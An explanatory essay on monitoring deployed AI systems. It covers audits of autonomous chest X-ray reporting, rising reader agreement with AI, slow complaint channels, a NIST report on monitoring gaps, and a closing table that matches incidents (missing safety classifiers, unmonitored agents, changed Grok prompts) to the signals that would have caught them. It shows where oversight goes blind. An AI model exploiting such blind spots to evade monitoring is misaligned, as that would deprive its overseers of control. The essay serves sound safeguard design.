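If AI reports some X-rays without a radiologist, hospitals have no human report to compare with the AI's. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) consider this for scans that the AI judges normal, in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. UK rules currently require a human to sign off each report, but one product already has European approval to report normal X-rays alone. Autonomous reporting would deprive hospitals of their usual audits of disagreements, so Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists report a random selection of the "normal" scans.

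Checking a modest sample of scans can reveal frequent errors, but not a small increase in rare ones. Suppose 0.5% of the scans the AI calls normal are actually abnormal, and a new scanner doubles this to 1%. In a sample of 300 "normal" scans, radiologists would expect to find one or two errors before the change and three after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nash and colleagues also warn that radiologists who rarely see normal scans may become less reliable at recognizing them, which would weaken the comparison further.

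A person who checks every AI result may become a less reliable safeguard over time. Luis and colleagues asked four readers at each of two UK sites to accept or reject AI results over ten sessions. Agreement with the AI stayed level at one site, but at the other the fitted trend rose from about 70% to 83%. The study had no confirmed diagnoses, so it is unclear whether the readers at the second site had learned to trust good results or had stopped checking carefully. If they had stopped checking carefully, rising agreement could hide a new fault.

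### Waiting for complaints

Complaints are easy to collect and can reveal problems that engineers did not expect, but they are slow and hard to interpret. Anthropic took most of August 2025 to distinguish real faults from the usual dissatisfaction. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quotes an expert who expects mainly unhappy people to answer feedback surveys.

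Failures with a shared cause can also look unrelated when they are reported one at a time. One Mayo algorithm outlines arteries in the head and neck so that specialists can make 3D images. During 2024 it failed more and more often, and the specialists had to draw the outlines themselves, which raised the median time from 19 to 44 minutes. They reported many of the failures, but each case looked different. Only the annual review, which examined the failures together, showed that many came from new photon-counting CT scanners. The algorithm failed because these scanners often produced larger images with thinner slices than it could handle. Mayo stopped sending it such images and began work on a new model.

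People are unlikely to complain about a missing safeguard, especially if they wanted a dangerous answer and got one. Doctors also often fail to report problems. Nash and colleagues expect adverse-event reports to be insufficient for AI that works alone, because reporting rates for medical devices are typically low.

### Confirmed outcomes

A biopsy result or a later cancer diagnosis is the strongest evidence that a medical model was right or wrong, but it is also the slowest to arrive. The hypothetical upgrade that lowers every score would reduce the share of cancers the model flags from 89% to 69%. To have a good chance of noticing that drop, a clinic would need roughly 30 confirmed cancers, which means screening about 3,000 women. Some of the missed cancers might also not be found until the next screening round, years later. The control chart would almost certainly show the same shift after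 400 women.

Hospitals can save time by using software to extract diagnoses from radiologists' reports. Kore and colleagues warn that a change in patients may affect this software as well as the model, so the model's measured accuracy could stay the same while its real accuracy falls.

Most answers from a language model never get a confirmed outcome. The employer using the vacation assistant might discover a wrong leave balance at the end of the year, but a company can seldom find out whether general advice turned out well.

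### Why the signals often go unwatched

NIST gathered the views of about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies in 2025, and reviewed 87 papers. Rao and colleagues sort the results into six categories of monitoring. "Functionality" covers whether a system still works as intended, and "operational" covers whether its infrastructure provides consistent service. Operational monitoring received relatively little attention in both the discussions and the papers. Infrastructure changes that alter a model's behavior can easily be missed if these two categories are split between teams, with one watching for slow servers and the other evaluating the model's answers.

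The experts said that trusted standards are lacking, logs are scattered across many systems, and developers and hosts each hold only part of the information. Some said it was unclear what to do after an alarm. The NIST report records opinions and tests no methods, but these problems closely match the incidents at AI companies. An alarm is of little use unless someone has the authority to act on it, for example by returning a clinic to human readers or restoring an old prompt.

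Records also have to last long enough for an investigation. Luis and colleagues lost the input and output data from one of their two sites because the platform deleted them after 30 days. They had planned to compare the sites but could compare only the readers' decisions.

### Which signals fit which incidents

The author inferred the matches below. Nobody has rerun these incidents with the monitors in place, and it is much easier to choose the right signal once the fault is known. Confirmed outcomes would not have given the first warning in any of these cases. Most of the earliest warnings would have come from signals that are easy to collect, but many of those signals would have had to be measured for one particular machine, account or type of session.

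| Incident | Signal likely to have warned first | Signal likely to have missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Software update on Scottish mammography machines | Version number in the image header, then a recall-rate chart | Run counts |
| Images that never reached the AI in the Scottish trial | Run counts compared with the number of women screened | Charts of the AI's scores |
| Low scores on the Philips device in Switzerland | A separate output chart for each device | One chart for all devices |
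| Mayo's renamed scan series and architecture change | Run counts for each algorithm | Total run count |
| Anthropic's routing fault | Server type recorded with each request | Probes that bypass the router |
| Stray languages in Claude and Codex | Output chart comparing the languages of question and answer | Run counts |
| Anthropic's compiler fault | Frequent probes at zero temperature on every chip type and at busy times | Occasional probes at quiet times |
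| Slightly worse answers from older Codex machines | Probe results for each type of machine | Average across all machines |
| Claude Code's deleted reasoning | Chart of cache use in resumed sessions | Probes with short sessions |
| Claude Code's word limit | Prompt-version alert followed by a broad probe set | Narrow probe set |
| Cloudflare's oversized file | Check on the number of features, or a chart of bot scores | Error counts on the older software |
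| Grok's political replies, May 2025 | Hash of the fixed instructions in the finished prompt | Probes of the model without that prompt |
| Grok's extremist posts, July 2025 | Hash of the fixed instructions in the finished prompt, then sampled human review | Hash of the prompt file alone |
| Anthropic's missing classifiers | Fake violations from a contractor's account | User complaints |
| Contractors' use of an API key | Run counts for each key and model | Probe sets |
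| Anthropic's unmonitored agents | Number of running agents compared with the number sending logs | Review of the logs that arrived |
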